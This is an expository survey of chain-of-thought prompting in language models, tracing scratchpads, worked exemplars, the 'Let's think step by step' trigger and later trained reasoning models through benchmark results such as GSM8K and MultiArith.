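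Even very strong models still need to work through intermediate steps. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 cases from Python and C++ programs, most of them from programming contests, without letting the models run any code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.8% right with reasoning set to high and 25.2% with reasoning off (which for OpenAI means minimal reasoning). With reasoning, it predicted 93.0% of final outputs on inputs that led to short runs and 77.0% on inputs that led to longer ones. The inputs that led to longer runs may also have been harder in other ways, so run length may not explain the whole drop. Accuracy was about 65% when the model had to give the values of variables inside a loop or just after it.

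### Taught or revealed

Nye and colleagues trained models to work in steps and also found that one of them could already do so to some extent. In the few-shot tests, they left the 137-billion-parameter model unchanged, yet its scores more than doubled when the prompt included three or four worked examples. In the trace with the misnamed variable, the model followed a small program correctly line by line and got only the variable's name wrong at the end. But the ability was unreliable, and the model failed on almost three quarters of the programs even when the researchers did not count the wrong name as an error.

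A worked example also shows the model what procedure to follow. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, tested what a scratchpad contributes when it appears only in the prompt. They gave three exemplars to a version of GPT-3 trained on code. For sums written in the usual way, the model did better with plain questions and answers than with the scratchpad, perhaps because it had seen so many sums in that form. When they put commas between the digits, plain exemplars failed completely, while the scratchpad brought a large improvement.

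The model could already add single digits, and the scratchpad let it use that ability on a form of the problem it could not otherwise solve. It needed the procedure spelled out, though. Accuracy fell when Akyürek and Akyürek left out the carries, and two phrases that merely told the model to work step by step did not help. The researchers tested only 100 pairs of numbers for each length and advised readers to check some of the results with more data.

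Training contributed much more in smaller models. After fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 50.7% of the polynomials with a scratchpad, while a model 17 times its size solved 20.1% from exemplars alone. Nye and colleagues tested long addition only after fine-tuning, so their results don't show what the models could do before it. The later work on Llama 3.1 gives a clearer comparison. The model correctly predicted the complete state after the next line of a program 10.6% of the time without training on traces and 96.3% of the time with it. An unfamiliar format may again have caused some of the untrained model's failures, but that model also chose the wrong next line almost half the time.

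Training on written steps also doesn't guarantee that a model learns a procedure the way a person would. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small models to add. They needed about 60,000 rounds of training without a scratchpad, 10,000 with a simple one, and 1,000 with a more detailed one. Yet neither scratchpad made the models learn the digits from right to left, the order in which a person has to work out the carries. With the simple scratchpad, they still learned the leftmost digits first.

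The scratchpad showed that the largest model of 2021 had some ability to carry out small steps, but the model needed exemplars or training to put them in order. Smaller models had to learn much of both the steps and their order. Someone also had to design a format or produce traces for the model to copy for every task, and Nye and colleagues proposed using reinforcement learning to avoid this work.

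## Chain-of-thought exemplars: worked examples in the prompt, January 2022

Two months after the scratchpad paper, Wei and colleagues found that the largest models could reason in steps without further training or a fixed format. They added a few sentences of reasoning before the answer to each example in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The models then wrote similar sentences before answering new questions. On GSM8K, this more than doubled the score of every model they tested that was known to have over 100 billion parameters.

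### The same questions with the reasoning written in

Wei and colleagues illustrated the method with two problems. The prompt contains the question about Roger's tennis balls, with its answer, and then the question about the cafeteria's apples, which the model has to answer. Only the answer to Roger's question differs between the two conditions:

| | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
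|---|---|---|
| Answer in the exemplar (5 balls and 2 cans of 3) | 11, with no working | Roger starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11, so the answer is 11. |
| Model's answer to the new question (23 apples, 20 used, 6 bought) | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3 apples are left. 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9. |

When the example in the prompt gave only the answer, the model also gave only an answer, 27, although the cafeteria never had more than 23 apples. When the example included the steps, the model wrote down the 3 apples left after lunch before adding the 6 new ones, so no single forward pass had to do both calculations.

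For the tests, Wei and colleagues wrote eight other exemplars, on subjects such as trees, parked cars and chocolates. In one, a server room has 9 computers and gains 5 more each day from Monday to Thursday. The reasoning multiplies 5 by 4 to get 20 and adds the original 9. Standard prompting used the same eight questions with only the final answers. Each model had one attempt at each problem and always generated the most probable next token.

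The researchers did not try different wordings to find exemplars that scored well, and they used the same eight on four of their five math benchmarks. The dispute over GPT-3 had lacked this kind of test.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" calls the added text a chain of thought rather than an explanation because explanations usually come after the answer. When the examples put the reasoning after the answer, or replaced it with dots, the models did about as well as with standard prompting.

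### From trained rationales to prompts

The idea of having a model write out its solution was almost five years old. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling and colleagues (2017) collected about 34,000 multiple-choice algebra problems like those in admission tests for business and graduate schools, then paid crowdworkers to write about 70,000 more like them. Each problem came with a rationale, a written solution that leads to the right option.

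Ling and colleagues trained a network from scratch on these rationales. The network wrote instructions, such as to divide one number by another, and a program carried them out and put the results into the text, so the network did not have to do the arithmetic itself. It chose an option only after writing the rationale.

Ling and colleagues' network got 36.4% of the test problems right, mostly ones that take one or two operations. Three more conventional networks trained on the same data scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing among five options, so the rationales were not enough by themselves. But Ling and colleagues also reported that their network failed without the rationales, because there were too many possible calculations to search through.

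In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the written solutions that come with GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems. When they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer instead of the full solution, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%, according to Kurtulush (2026) in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*.

Both projects needed thousands of written solutions and a separately trained model. Wei and colleagues needed eight short solutions and no training, and they could apply the same model to another task by changing the exemplars. They also tested their method on AQuA, the problem collection of Ling and colleagues, using four exemplars from its training set. PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters, scored 35.8%, about as well as the 2017 network had done after training on 100,000 problems. Codex, OpenAI's model trained on computer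 code, scored 45.3%. These models had cost far more to train, so the saving was in the work needed for each new task.

### Results on math word problems

The first version of the paper, in January 2022, covered only LaMDA, Google's model for conversation. The results that made the method famous came in later versions, which added PaLM, a newer version of GPT-3, and Codex. The largest models scored as follows on GSM8K:

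| Model | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The previous best was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 whose candidate solutions were ranked by a second trained model. PaLM solved only about 25 more of the 1,319 test problems, too few to show that prompting was the better method. Cobbe and colleagues had also used a calculator for the arithmetic; with one, PaLM reached 58.6% and Codex 65.4%. The comparison with standard prompting is much stronger evidence for chain-of-thought prompting, because the model and the questions were the same and the score more than tripled.

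The models can't have learned the necessary math from the eight exemplars, none of which takes more than two steps or involves a percentage. PaLM solved a problem in which Stephen's groceries cost $40 and the delivery company adds a 25% fee, $3 for delivery and a $4 tip. It worked out that 25% of $40 is $10 and added everything up to $57. The exemplars got PaLM to write the steps first, and it could already do the math. This is elicitation in the sense Branwen meant in 2020.

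The gain depended heavily on how many steps a problem takes. MAWPS, another collection of word problems, has four parts, and the easiest, SingleOp, needs only one operation. For example, a box holds 7 bottle caps and Linda puts in 7 more. In the following table, each cell gives the score with standard prompting and then the score with a chain of thought:

| Part of MAWPS | GPT-3 | Codex | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
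| SingleOp | 90.9% → 88.8% | 93.1% → 91.8% | 94.1% → 94.1% |
| AddSub | 83.3% → 81.3% | 90.9% → 89.1% | 93.9% → 91.9% |
| SingleEq | 82.7% → 86.6% | 86.8% → 93.1% | 86.5% → 92.3% |
| MultiArith | 33.8% → 91.7% | 44.0% → 96.2% | 42.2% → 94.7% |

The MAWPS score is the average of its four parts. PaLM's average rose by 14 points, and about 13 of those came from MultiArith, the part whose problems take several steps.

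LaMDA's results suggest that a chain of thought helps little on one-step problems even when the starting score leaves room to improve. LaMDA solved 73.2% of the SingleOp problems with standard prompting and only 76.2% with a chain of thought. On the multi-step problems of MultiArith, its score rose from 7.6% to 44.9%. A problem that takes one operation has no intermediate result to write down, and the added sentences mostly repeat the question.

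The gains were smaller on the remaining benchmarks. PaLM's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 79.0% on SVAMP, where standard prompting had already beaten the best fine-tuned model, and from 72.1% to 73.9% on ASDiv, a varied set of mostly easier problems. On AQuA, LaMDA's accuracy fell from 25.5% to 20.6%, roughly chance.

### Commonsense questions

Wei and colleagues also wrote chains of thought for five tests of everyday knowledge. Besides CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, they used one on working out dates, one on whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and one called SayCan, in which the model turns a request into a list of actions for a robot. The results were more mixed than in math:

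| Task | GPT-3 | Codex | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.5% → 73.5% | 82.3% → 77.9% | 78.1% → 79.9% |
| StrategyQA | 65.9% → 65.4% | 67.1% → 73.2% | 68.6% → 77.8% |
| Dates | 43.8% → 52.1% | 49.0% → 64.8% | 49.0% → 65.3% |
| Sports | 69.6% → 82.4% | 71.7% → 98.5% | 80.5% → 95.4% |
| Robot planning | 81.7% → 87.5% | 85.8% → 88.3% | 80.8% → 91.7% |

PaLM's score on StrategyQA, reported as 77.8% in the paper's full results and 75.6% in its main text, beat the previous best of 69.4%. On the sports test, PaLM did better than an unaided sports enthusiast, who scored 84%. The robot test had only 120 requests, so PaLM's gain there is about 13 requests.

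The exemplars suggest why sports improved so much and CommonsenseQA so little. One sports exemplar asks whether it is plausible that João Moutinho caught a screen pass in the NFC championship. The chain of thought states that Moutinho is a soccer player and that the NFC championship is part of American football, then concludes that the sentence is implausible. The model has to retrieve two facts and compare them, and writing out the steps lets it do this one step at a time.

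For the question about where Sammy should go to find people, the chain of thought is only that the answer must be a place with many people and that, of the choices, only populated areas qualify. This restates the question and then picks an option, so the model still has to do the difficult part in one step. LaMDA copied the pattern when asked what a dog needs aside from water and nourishment. It wrote that, of the choices, only a bone is something a dog needs, and missed the expected answer, "lots of attention". GPT-3 and Codex both did worse on CommonsenseQA with these chains of thought than without them.

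A model can also write out its steps and still reason from a bad premise. When asked whether Harry Potter could book a flight on Asiana Airlines, LaMDA wrote that he is a fictional character and can therefore do anything, so the answer is yes.

### Letters and coins

Some of the largest gains came on the two toy tasks. LaMDA joined the last letters of two-word names correctly 5.8% of the time with standard prompting and 77.5% of the time with a chain of thought. On the coin-flip task, its accuracy rose from 49.0%, about chance, to 99.6%. PaLM solved nearly every example in both tasks with a chain of thought, though it could already do the coin flips without one.

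Here the exemplars did supply the method. For "Elon Musk", the chain of thought gives the last letter of each word and then joins them, and the model only has to repeat this with another name. In the coin task, the chain of thought counts the people who flipped the coin and identifies the number as odd or even. Wei and colleagues called these toy tasks for that reason. The scores therefore show that a model can follow a demonstrated procedure, whereas GSM8K requires it to find one.

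LaMDA often went wrong in a single small step. For "Daniel Friedman", it wrote that the last letter of "Friedman" is "m" and answered "lm". Since the network receives tokens rather than letters, even this step depends on what it has learned about spelling. In another case, two people left the coin alone, but LaMDA wrote that one of them had flipped it. Its later steps were correct, but this error made the answer wrong. Wei and colleagues also ran a harder test, with longer names and more flips than the exemplars contained.

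### Changing the authors, the examples and their order

Marcus and Davis had objected that nobody can know in advance which wording of a prompt will work. To find out how much the wording mattered, two other members of the team, called Annotators B and C, wrote their own reasoning for the same questions. They had no instructions beyond writing out the steps that lead to the answer. LaMDA's scores were:

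| Task | Standard prompting | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| MAWPS | 43.2% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 60.1% |
| Sports | 59.5% | 85.8% | 75.4% | 81.1% |
| Last letters | 5.8% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 68.1% |
| Coin flip | 49.0% | 99.6% | 77.5% | 71.4% |

All three versions beat standard prompting. The main results used Annotator A's version, which scored lowest on both math benchmarks, so the researchers had not picked the highest-scoring prompt there. But A's version did best on the sports and coin-flip tasks, where someone who repeated the experiment with their own wording would probably score lower than the published result.

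All three annotators knew what the experiment was for, so Wei and colleagues also drew three random sets of eight short problems from GSM8K's training data, with solutions by crowdworkers who had no background in machine learning. LaMDA scored 12.6% or 12.7% on GSM8K with each set, and between 53.9% and 60.9% on MAWPS. The exemplars from GSM8K worked no better on GSM8K than the researchers' own, which fits the idea that the exemplars mainly showed the model how to answer. A deliberately terse version of annotator A's reasoning scored 11.1% on GSM8K but did slightly better than the original on MAWPS.

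The order of the exemplars made little difference in most tasks. On GSM8K, the scores for five random orders had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 0.4 points. The coin-flip task was again the exception, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points when the exemplars used Annotator C's reasoning. Wei and colleagues suspected that several exemplars in a row with the same answer, yes or no, biased the model toward that answer.

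The gains also generally held with different numbers of exemplars. Standard prompting still performed worse than chain-of-thought prompting when the number of question-and-answer pairs was increased from 8 to 16.

The strongest evidence that wording could still decide the outcome comes from preliminary experiments in which the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried their best and could not write a chain of thought that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they might have concluded that the model could not reverse a list. As with prompting without a chain of thought, then, a failure does not prove that the model cannot do the task.

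Nearly all these checks used LaMDA, because further tests on GPT-3 and PaLM were limited and expensive. The same prompts helped several models in math, but results on CommonsenseQA show that the same chain of thought can help one model and hurt another.

### Three conditions for a large gain

The rule of thumb Wei and colleagues drew from these results is that a chain of thought helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and the scaling curve is flat, meaning that larger models do little better with standard prompting. PaLM on GSM8K meets all three conditions. With standard prompting, the 62-billion-parameter version solved 9.6% of the problems and the 540-billion-parameter version only 17.9%. On SVAMP, the same increase in size raised the score from 48.2% to 69.4%, and a chain of thought added much less than it did on GSM8K.

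The researchers presented the rule as an intuition, and it rests on the same experiments it is supposed to explain. The condition about the scaling curve has the weakest support. With standard prompting, PaLM's score on MultiArith rose steeply between the two sizes, from 7.3% to 42.2%, yet a chain of thought raised it by another 52.5 points, more than on GSM8K. Both benchmarks consist of problems with several steps, and standard prompting left most of the problems in each unsolved.

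The condition about multi-step tasks has held up well. Kurtulush compared direct answers with written steps in three newer open models, keeping the direct answers on GSM8K too short to include any working. With written steps, Qwen-2.5-32B's score on GSM8K rose from 39.9% to 93.8%. None of the models gained more than 4.6 points on either of two multiple-choice tests, the 57-subject test by Hendrycks and colleagues and the ARC science questions. But direct scores on these tests were already high, up to 94.5%, and Kurtulush warns that the models may have seen some of the questions in training. The small gains therefore may not mean that the questions need no intermediate steps.

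In a much larger survey, covering more than 100 papers and 20 datasets, Sprague and colleagues (2025) also found that a chain of thought helps mainly with math and symbolic tasks. According to Kurtulush, they traced 95% of the gain on the 57-subject test to questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. This suggests that PaLM's improvement on some commonsense tasks in 2022 was not typical of questions about general knowledge.

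The condition about size now holds least well. In the same experiments by Kurtulush, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gained 68 points on GSM8K, while models of about that size had gained nothing from a chain of thought in 2022.

### What became of the exemplars

Grade-school word problems are now easy for leading models. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. In a March 2026 test described in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models lost at most 2 points when a clearly irrelevant fact was added to such problems.

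Many newer models write out steps without being shown how, because their training included large numbers of worked solutions. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them with the original eight exemplars and an instruction to reason step by step. After the researchers corrected a flaw in the marking, the models did best with the instruction alone. The marking program had taken the last number in the text as the answer, while the models had been told to put it in a box. The exemplars had seemed to help mainly because they taught the models to present the answer in the form the program expected. In older models such as LLaMA2-7B, exemplars still improved the reasoning.

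Exemplars can even lower a model's accuracy. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in math. It solved 83.8% of GSM8K when the prompt contained only the problem, and at most 74.2% when the prompt also contained examples from the training set. With its own correct solutions as examples, it scored up to 83.6%, or up to 85.5% if it had written those solutions after the words "Let's think step by step". The drop seems to have come from having to imitate someone else's way of writing a solution, rather than from the presence of examples.

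The same experiments show that a model's score can depend heavily on how its answer is extracted. With one example from the training set, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% when a program searched for the dataset's answer format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final answer separately.

Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, still benefited from examples. It solved 67.3% of the problems without them, up to 80.3% with examples from the training set, and up to 84.4% with its own correct solutions as examples. Given only a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it began with the wrong answer, 16 liters, reached the correct answer, 15, along the way, and then reasoned its way back to 16. Examples that put the reasoning first discourage the model from starting with an answer, but so does the short prompt "Let's think step by step", which raised its score to 81.4% without any examples.

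## "Let's think step by step": the prompt without examples, May 2022

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed that a large model would write out similar reasoning without worked examples if its answer began with "Let's think step by step." They used the same sentence on twelve benchmarks, so nobody had to write example solutions for each new task. Reynolds and McDonell had proposed such a sentence in 2021 but had tried theirs on only a few questions. Most of the new experiments used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

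### Two prompts for one problem

In one MultiArith problem, Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbors and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day. How long will the candy last? When text-davinci-002 had to answer at once, it wrote "3 days", and it gave the same wrong answer after eight exemplars that showed only answers. Kojima and colleagues ran the model twice instead:

| Stage | Text given to the model | What the model adds |
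|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The question and "Let's think step by step." | Megan has 16 pieces in total. At 8 a day, they last two days. |
| Answer | All of the above and "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" | 2 |

The second stage is needed to extract the answer. Wei and colleagues' examples all ended with "The answer is", so the model copied the phrase and a program could search for it. Without examples, the model may state its result anywhere or not at all. In another problem, Wendy sells 6 chocolate bars at $3 each. The model began to set up an equation, reached the limit of 128 tokens before solving it, and then answered $12 instead of $18.

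After the second stage, a program recorded the first number in the model's reply. From a reply such as "probably 375 and 376", it would record 375.

### Results in arithmetic

The trigger sentence raised scores on multi-step problems far more than answer-only exemplars did. In the following table, the PaLM scores with exemplars come from Wei and colleagues:

| Prompt | text-davinci-002, MultiArith | text-davinci-002, GSM8K | PaLM, MultiArith | PaLM, GSM8K |
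|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, direct answer | 17.7% | 10.4% | 25.5% | 12.5% |
| Eight exemplars with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% | 42.2% | 17.9% |
| Trigger sentence | 78.7% | 40.7% | 66.1% | 43.0% |
| Eight exemplars with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% | 94.7% | 56.9% |

Examples with steps still worked best, but on GSM8K the sentence alone gave text-davinci-002 about four fifths of the improvement it got from eight worked solutions. With two worked solutions, the model scored 41.3%, hardly better than with the sentence. Most of the benefit on this benchmark therefore came from getting the model to write steps at all, rather than from showing it what good steps look like.

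Adding "Let's think step by step" also made PaLM fail some GSM8K problems that it had solved when asked for a direct answer. These made up 4.8% of the problems, while 35.3% went from wrong to right. Some of the new failures were not reasoning errors, because PaLM sometimes responded to the sentence with only line breaks.

Others were real mistakes. In one problem, Marissa has walked 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail, so she must walk the other 6 miles in one hour. PaLM gave the correct speed, 6 miles per hour, when it answered directly, but when it wrote out steps, it applied the average to the remaining distance and answered 4.

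Text-davinci-002 gained little on the easier collections, as Wei and colleagues had found with exemplars. Its score rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on SingleEq and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub. It also sometimes kept calculating after reaching the correct answer. Asked what a restaurant would charge a group of 15 if the 8 children ate free and the adults paid $5 each, it worked out $35 for the 7 adults, then added the 8 children and answered $43.

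### How extraction changed the baseline

Kojima and colleagues repeated most of the tests with a second way of extracting the answer. Their usual extraction prompt named the expected format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is", while the alternative was simply "The answer is". Each cell below gives the score for a direct answer and then the score with the trigger sentence:

| Benchmark | Prompt that names the format | Plain prompt |
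|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, four people | 12.8% → 91.4% | 53.8% → 87.8% |
| StrategyQA | 12.7% → 54.8% | 54.3% → 52.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% → 64.6% | 72.6% → 64.0% |
| Dates | 49.3% → 67.5% | 33.6% → 61.8% |
| MultiArith | 17.7% → 78.7% | 22.7% → 79.3% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% → 40.7% | 12.5% → 40.5% |

Guessing on yes-or-no questions gets about half of them right, so the 12.8% on the coin task is a poor measure of how well the model could keep track of a coin. Many replies probably contained no usable "yes" or "no". With the plain prompt, the baseline rises to about chance and the gain shrinks from 79 points to 34, which is still large. On StrategyQA, an apparent gain of 42 points becomes a loss of 2. Kojima and colleagues reported both sets of scores and did not claim any improvement on commonsense questions. The choice of prompt hardly affects the arithmetic results.

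The program's rules could also cause an undecided reply to be marked correct. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model listed exercise, diet and sleep and concluded that the answer was "B, C, and D". The program took the first letter, B for "exercise", which was right. When the researchers read 50 CommonsenseQA replies that the program had marked correct, they found faulty reasoning in 11, often because the model had not settled on one option.

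The way a program extracts the answer from a model's text can still decide the result of a comparison. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested a method in which the model first writes and solves its own practice questions. The method's measured accuracy changed by more than 30 points depending on whether the program read the first or last answer in the text.

### Common sense

The clearest failure was on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell with both extraction prompts. Kojima and colleagues sorted 50 of the wrong replies and attributed 62% to commonsense mistakes and 28% to logical mistakes. Many of the individual steps were reasonable. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model wrote that it would be in a child's room and that a child's room is usually in a house, so the answer was "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen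 when it answered directly.

Kojima and colleagues took such replies as a sign that the sentence improved commonsense reasoning even where the score did not show it. The toy car example is weak support for this view. The model's steps are logical, but several of the options could be true and the question asks for the most fitting one. The extra deduction led the model away from that answer.

### Sixteen sentences

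To see how much the wording mattered, Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen trigger sentences with text-davinci-002 on MultiArith. The direct-answer baseline was 17.7%.

| Type | Trigger sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages reasoning | Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| | First, | 77.3% |
| | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| | Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
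| | Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8% |
| | Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| | Let's think | 57.5% |
| | Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7% |
| | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| | Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7% |
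| | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |
| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| | Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |

All nine sentences that encourage reasoning scored far above the baseline, and none of the other seven beat it by more than about a point. So extra words before the answer were not enough to raise the score much. The single word "First," worked almost as well as the best sentence, probably because the most likely continuation is the first of several steps.

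The replies to the candy problem show how the added sentence can change the model's response. After "Let's think", the model continued "about this in terms of days" and answered 16. After the words about the earth, it wrote that "we can see that the candy would last her 8 days", which follows grammatically from the opening but includes no calculation. When the sentence called for a wrong answer, the model gave 3 days, called this incorrect, and replaced it with 4.

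The 33-point spread among sensible sentences partly supports Marcus and Davis's complaint about wording. "Let's think step by step" was also the best of sixteen prompts tested on this benchmark, so its score there may be slightly inflated. But it beat "First," by only about eight of the 600 problems, and it also worked on tasks as different as joining letters and calculating dates. For example, it raised accuracy at joining the last letters of four-word names from 0.2% to 57.6%.

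Exemplars proved more fragile when they did not match the task. Kojima and colleagues took worked examples from CommonsenseQA and put them before problems from two math benchmarks:

| Prompt | MultiArith | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| Exemplars from CommonsenseQA | 27.0% | 31.9% |
| Trigger sentence | 78.7% | 33.5% |
| Exemplars for math problems | 88.2% | 39.0% |

(The paper reports 93.0% for the right exemplars on MultiArith in its main comparison and 88.2% in this one.) The mismatched exemplars reduced accuracy much less on AQuA, which is multiple-choice like CommonsenseQA. This suggests that the model took the answer format from the exemplars more than any method of reasoning.

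On MultiArith, it also copied their brevity. In one problem, Paige and her friends recycle 16 pounds of paper and earn a point for every 4 pounds. The model wrote only that they "would have earned 3 points for recycling paper", without dividing 16 by 4.

### Was the ability already there?

Kojima and colleagues took their results as a hint of "untapped and understudied" abilities in large models. Adding the sentence changed neither the model's parameters nor the information it had about the task, so text-davinci-002 must already have been able to solve these problems. But it may have learned to solve them, or to respond to such a sentence, when OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI had not published the details of that training.

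Scores on MultiArith for three versions of GPT-3 help to separate the possibilities:

| Model | Direct answer | Trigger sentence | Eight exemplars with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.3% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001, trained on instructions | 8.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002, trained on instructions | 17.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |

The sentence helped even the original model, which had no instruction training, but that model still failed four problems out of five. Most of the 78.7% score therefore depended on changes OpenAI had made since 2020. Text-davinci-001 did better with the sentence than with exemplars, which suggests that instruction training had made it more responsive to a request for steps.

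PaLM is better evidence for an untapped ability. It had not been through OpenAI's instruction training either, and adding "Let's think step by step" more than tripled its score on GSM8K.

Memorized answers probably don't explain the gains. Kojima and colleagues pointed out that the gains appeared in several large models and many kinds of task. The training data for text-davinci-002 also ended in June 2021, a few months before Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K, so the model had probably not read those problems, though it may well have read thousands of worked solutions to similar ones. The results don't fully support the claim that a simple prompt can extract "broad cognitive capabilities," since they showed clear gains in math and in tasks with definite rules but none on commonsense questions.

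A newer experiment suggests that models can sometimes reach the right answer with far less writing. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally for each token, from a model's written reasoning. They inserted these one at a time into a run with the direct prompt and noted which ones led to the correct answer. From those they calculated a direction for each question, then turned the direct prompt's last hidden state toward it once, before the model began to write.

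Across 25 tasks, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for a chain of thought, and used about a tenth as many tokens. But the researchers had to know the right answer to sort the hidden states, so the method can't be used to solve new problems.

### Which tasks benefit

The uneven results of 2022 proved typical. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a 2024 survey by Sprague, Yin and colleagues, gathered 1,218 comparisons. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks (such as following a series of coin flips), 12.3 in math and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

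Their own tests of 14 models, with prompts like those of Kojima and colleagues, showed the same pattern. Gains on GSM8K reached 66.9 points, while scores on commonsense and reading-comprehension questions changed little or not at all. The steps helped mostly with calculation. Models did even better when they only translated a problem into formal terms and a separate program solved it.

These comparisons may even be biased in favor of chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues noted that it uses more computation than a direct answer, and that a fair test would give the direct method the same amount, for example by combining answers to several prompts.

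### A sentence that newer models hardly need

Kojima and colleagues left open the question of how to find better trigger sentences automatically. Other researchers soon used language models to propose candidates and kept those that scored best. On newer models, though, the exact wording has made little difference.

In July 2026, Preet and colleagues tested "Let me think step by step" and four more elaborate ways of getting a model to reason on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, ranging from medicine to competition math. For eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, which had not been asked to reason in any other way, the sentence raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 52.7%. All five methods produced gains of 3.9 to 4.7 points, and the differences among them were too small to be meaningful. For four models that already reason by default, the sentence made no measurable difference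 (70.8% without it, 70.7% with it).

A gain of 4 points is far below the 61 points on MultiArith in 2022, but the tests differ. Many questions in the test with the smaller gain depend more on knowledge than on calculation, and "Let's think step by step" never helped much with such questions. GSM8K allows a closer comparison. There, the sentence helped Llama-3.1-8B considerably, but Pushkin and colleagues measured a gain of only 2.3 points each for Mathstral and Qwen2.5-7B, which had stronger math training.

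"Let's think step by step" still helps some strong models. *QuantumBench* (2025), a set of questions about quantum science, tested the prompt on ten models without built-in reasoning. Most improved little, but some of the best, including GPT-4.1 and the chat version of GPT-5, improved the most. A weak model may not know enough physics for written steps to help.

### From prompted to trained reasoning

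The main reason for the decline is that developers began to train models to reason step by step. An early example is Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text. According to *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), it was trained to use a marked part of its output as working memory for this reasoning. OpenAI took the idea further in 2024 with o1, and DeepSeek followed in 2025 with R1, an open model.

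*Semantic Deception* (2025) contrasts the reasoning models o1 and R1, which always write a chain of thought before they answer, with GPT-4o, which can write one on request as part of its answer. The developers of o1 and R1 trained them to do this partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what it produces instead of giving it a text to imitate. Users can read R1's reasoning, but OpenAI keeps o1's hidden. DeepSeek's V3 also writes out steps unprompted although it is not a reasoning model, so the distinction is not absolute.

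This training produces longer reasoning than the few sentences models wrote in 2022, and o1 learned to try different strategies and to recognize its own mistakes. Models do not seem to pick up these habits from exemplars. When Cheng and colleagues put solutions written by R1 into the prompts of ordinary Qwen2.5 models, the models rarely did better than with a plain instruction to reason step by step, and they did not start checking their own work.

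By November 2026, every leading model reasoned in this way, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models. Users of OpenAI's models now choose an effort level, from none to the maximum, and pay for the reasoning tokens. Such a setting gets a model to reason more reliably than a sentence in the prompt did, but it does not always turn reasoning off. Preet and colleagues found that the original GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they requested no reasoning.

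They also found that turning on the reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 61.2% to 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.1 points. Raising the limit on reasoning tokens eightfold added at most another 2.1 points for any of the four models they compared, mainly because the models used no more than a fifth of the higher limit.

Researchers have found that prompting a reasoning model not to reason can sometimes help. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared models with and without their long reasoning by whether at least one of several attempts was correct. As the number of attempts grew, models that skipped the reasoning matched or outperformed the same models using it, with far fewer tokens. This measure suits tasks where a program can check each attempt. It is less relevant to a user who needs a single answer and cannot tell which attempt is right.

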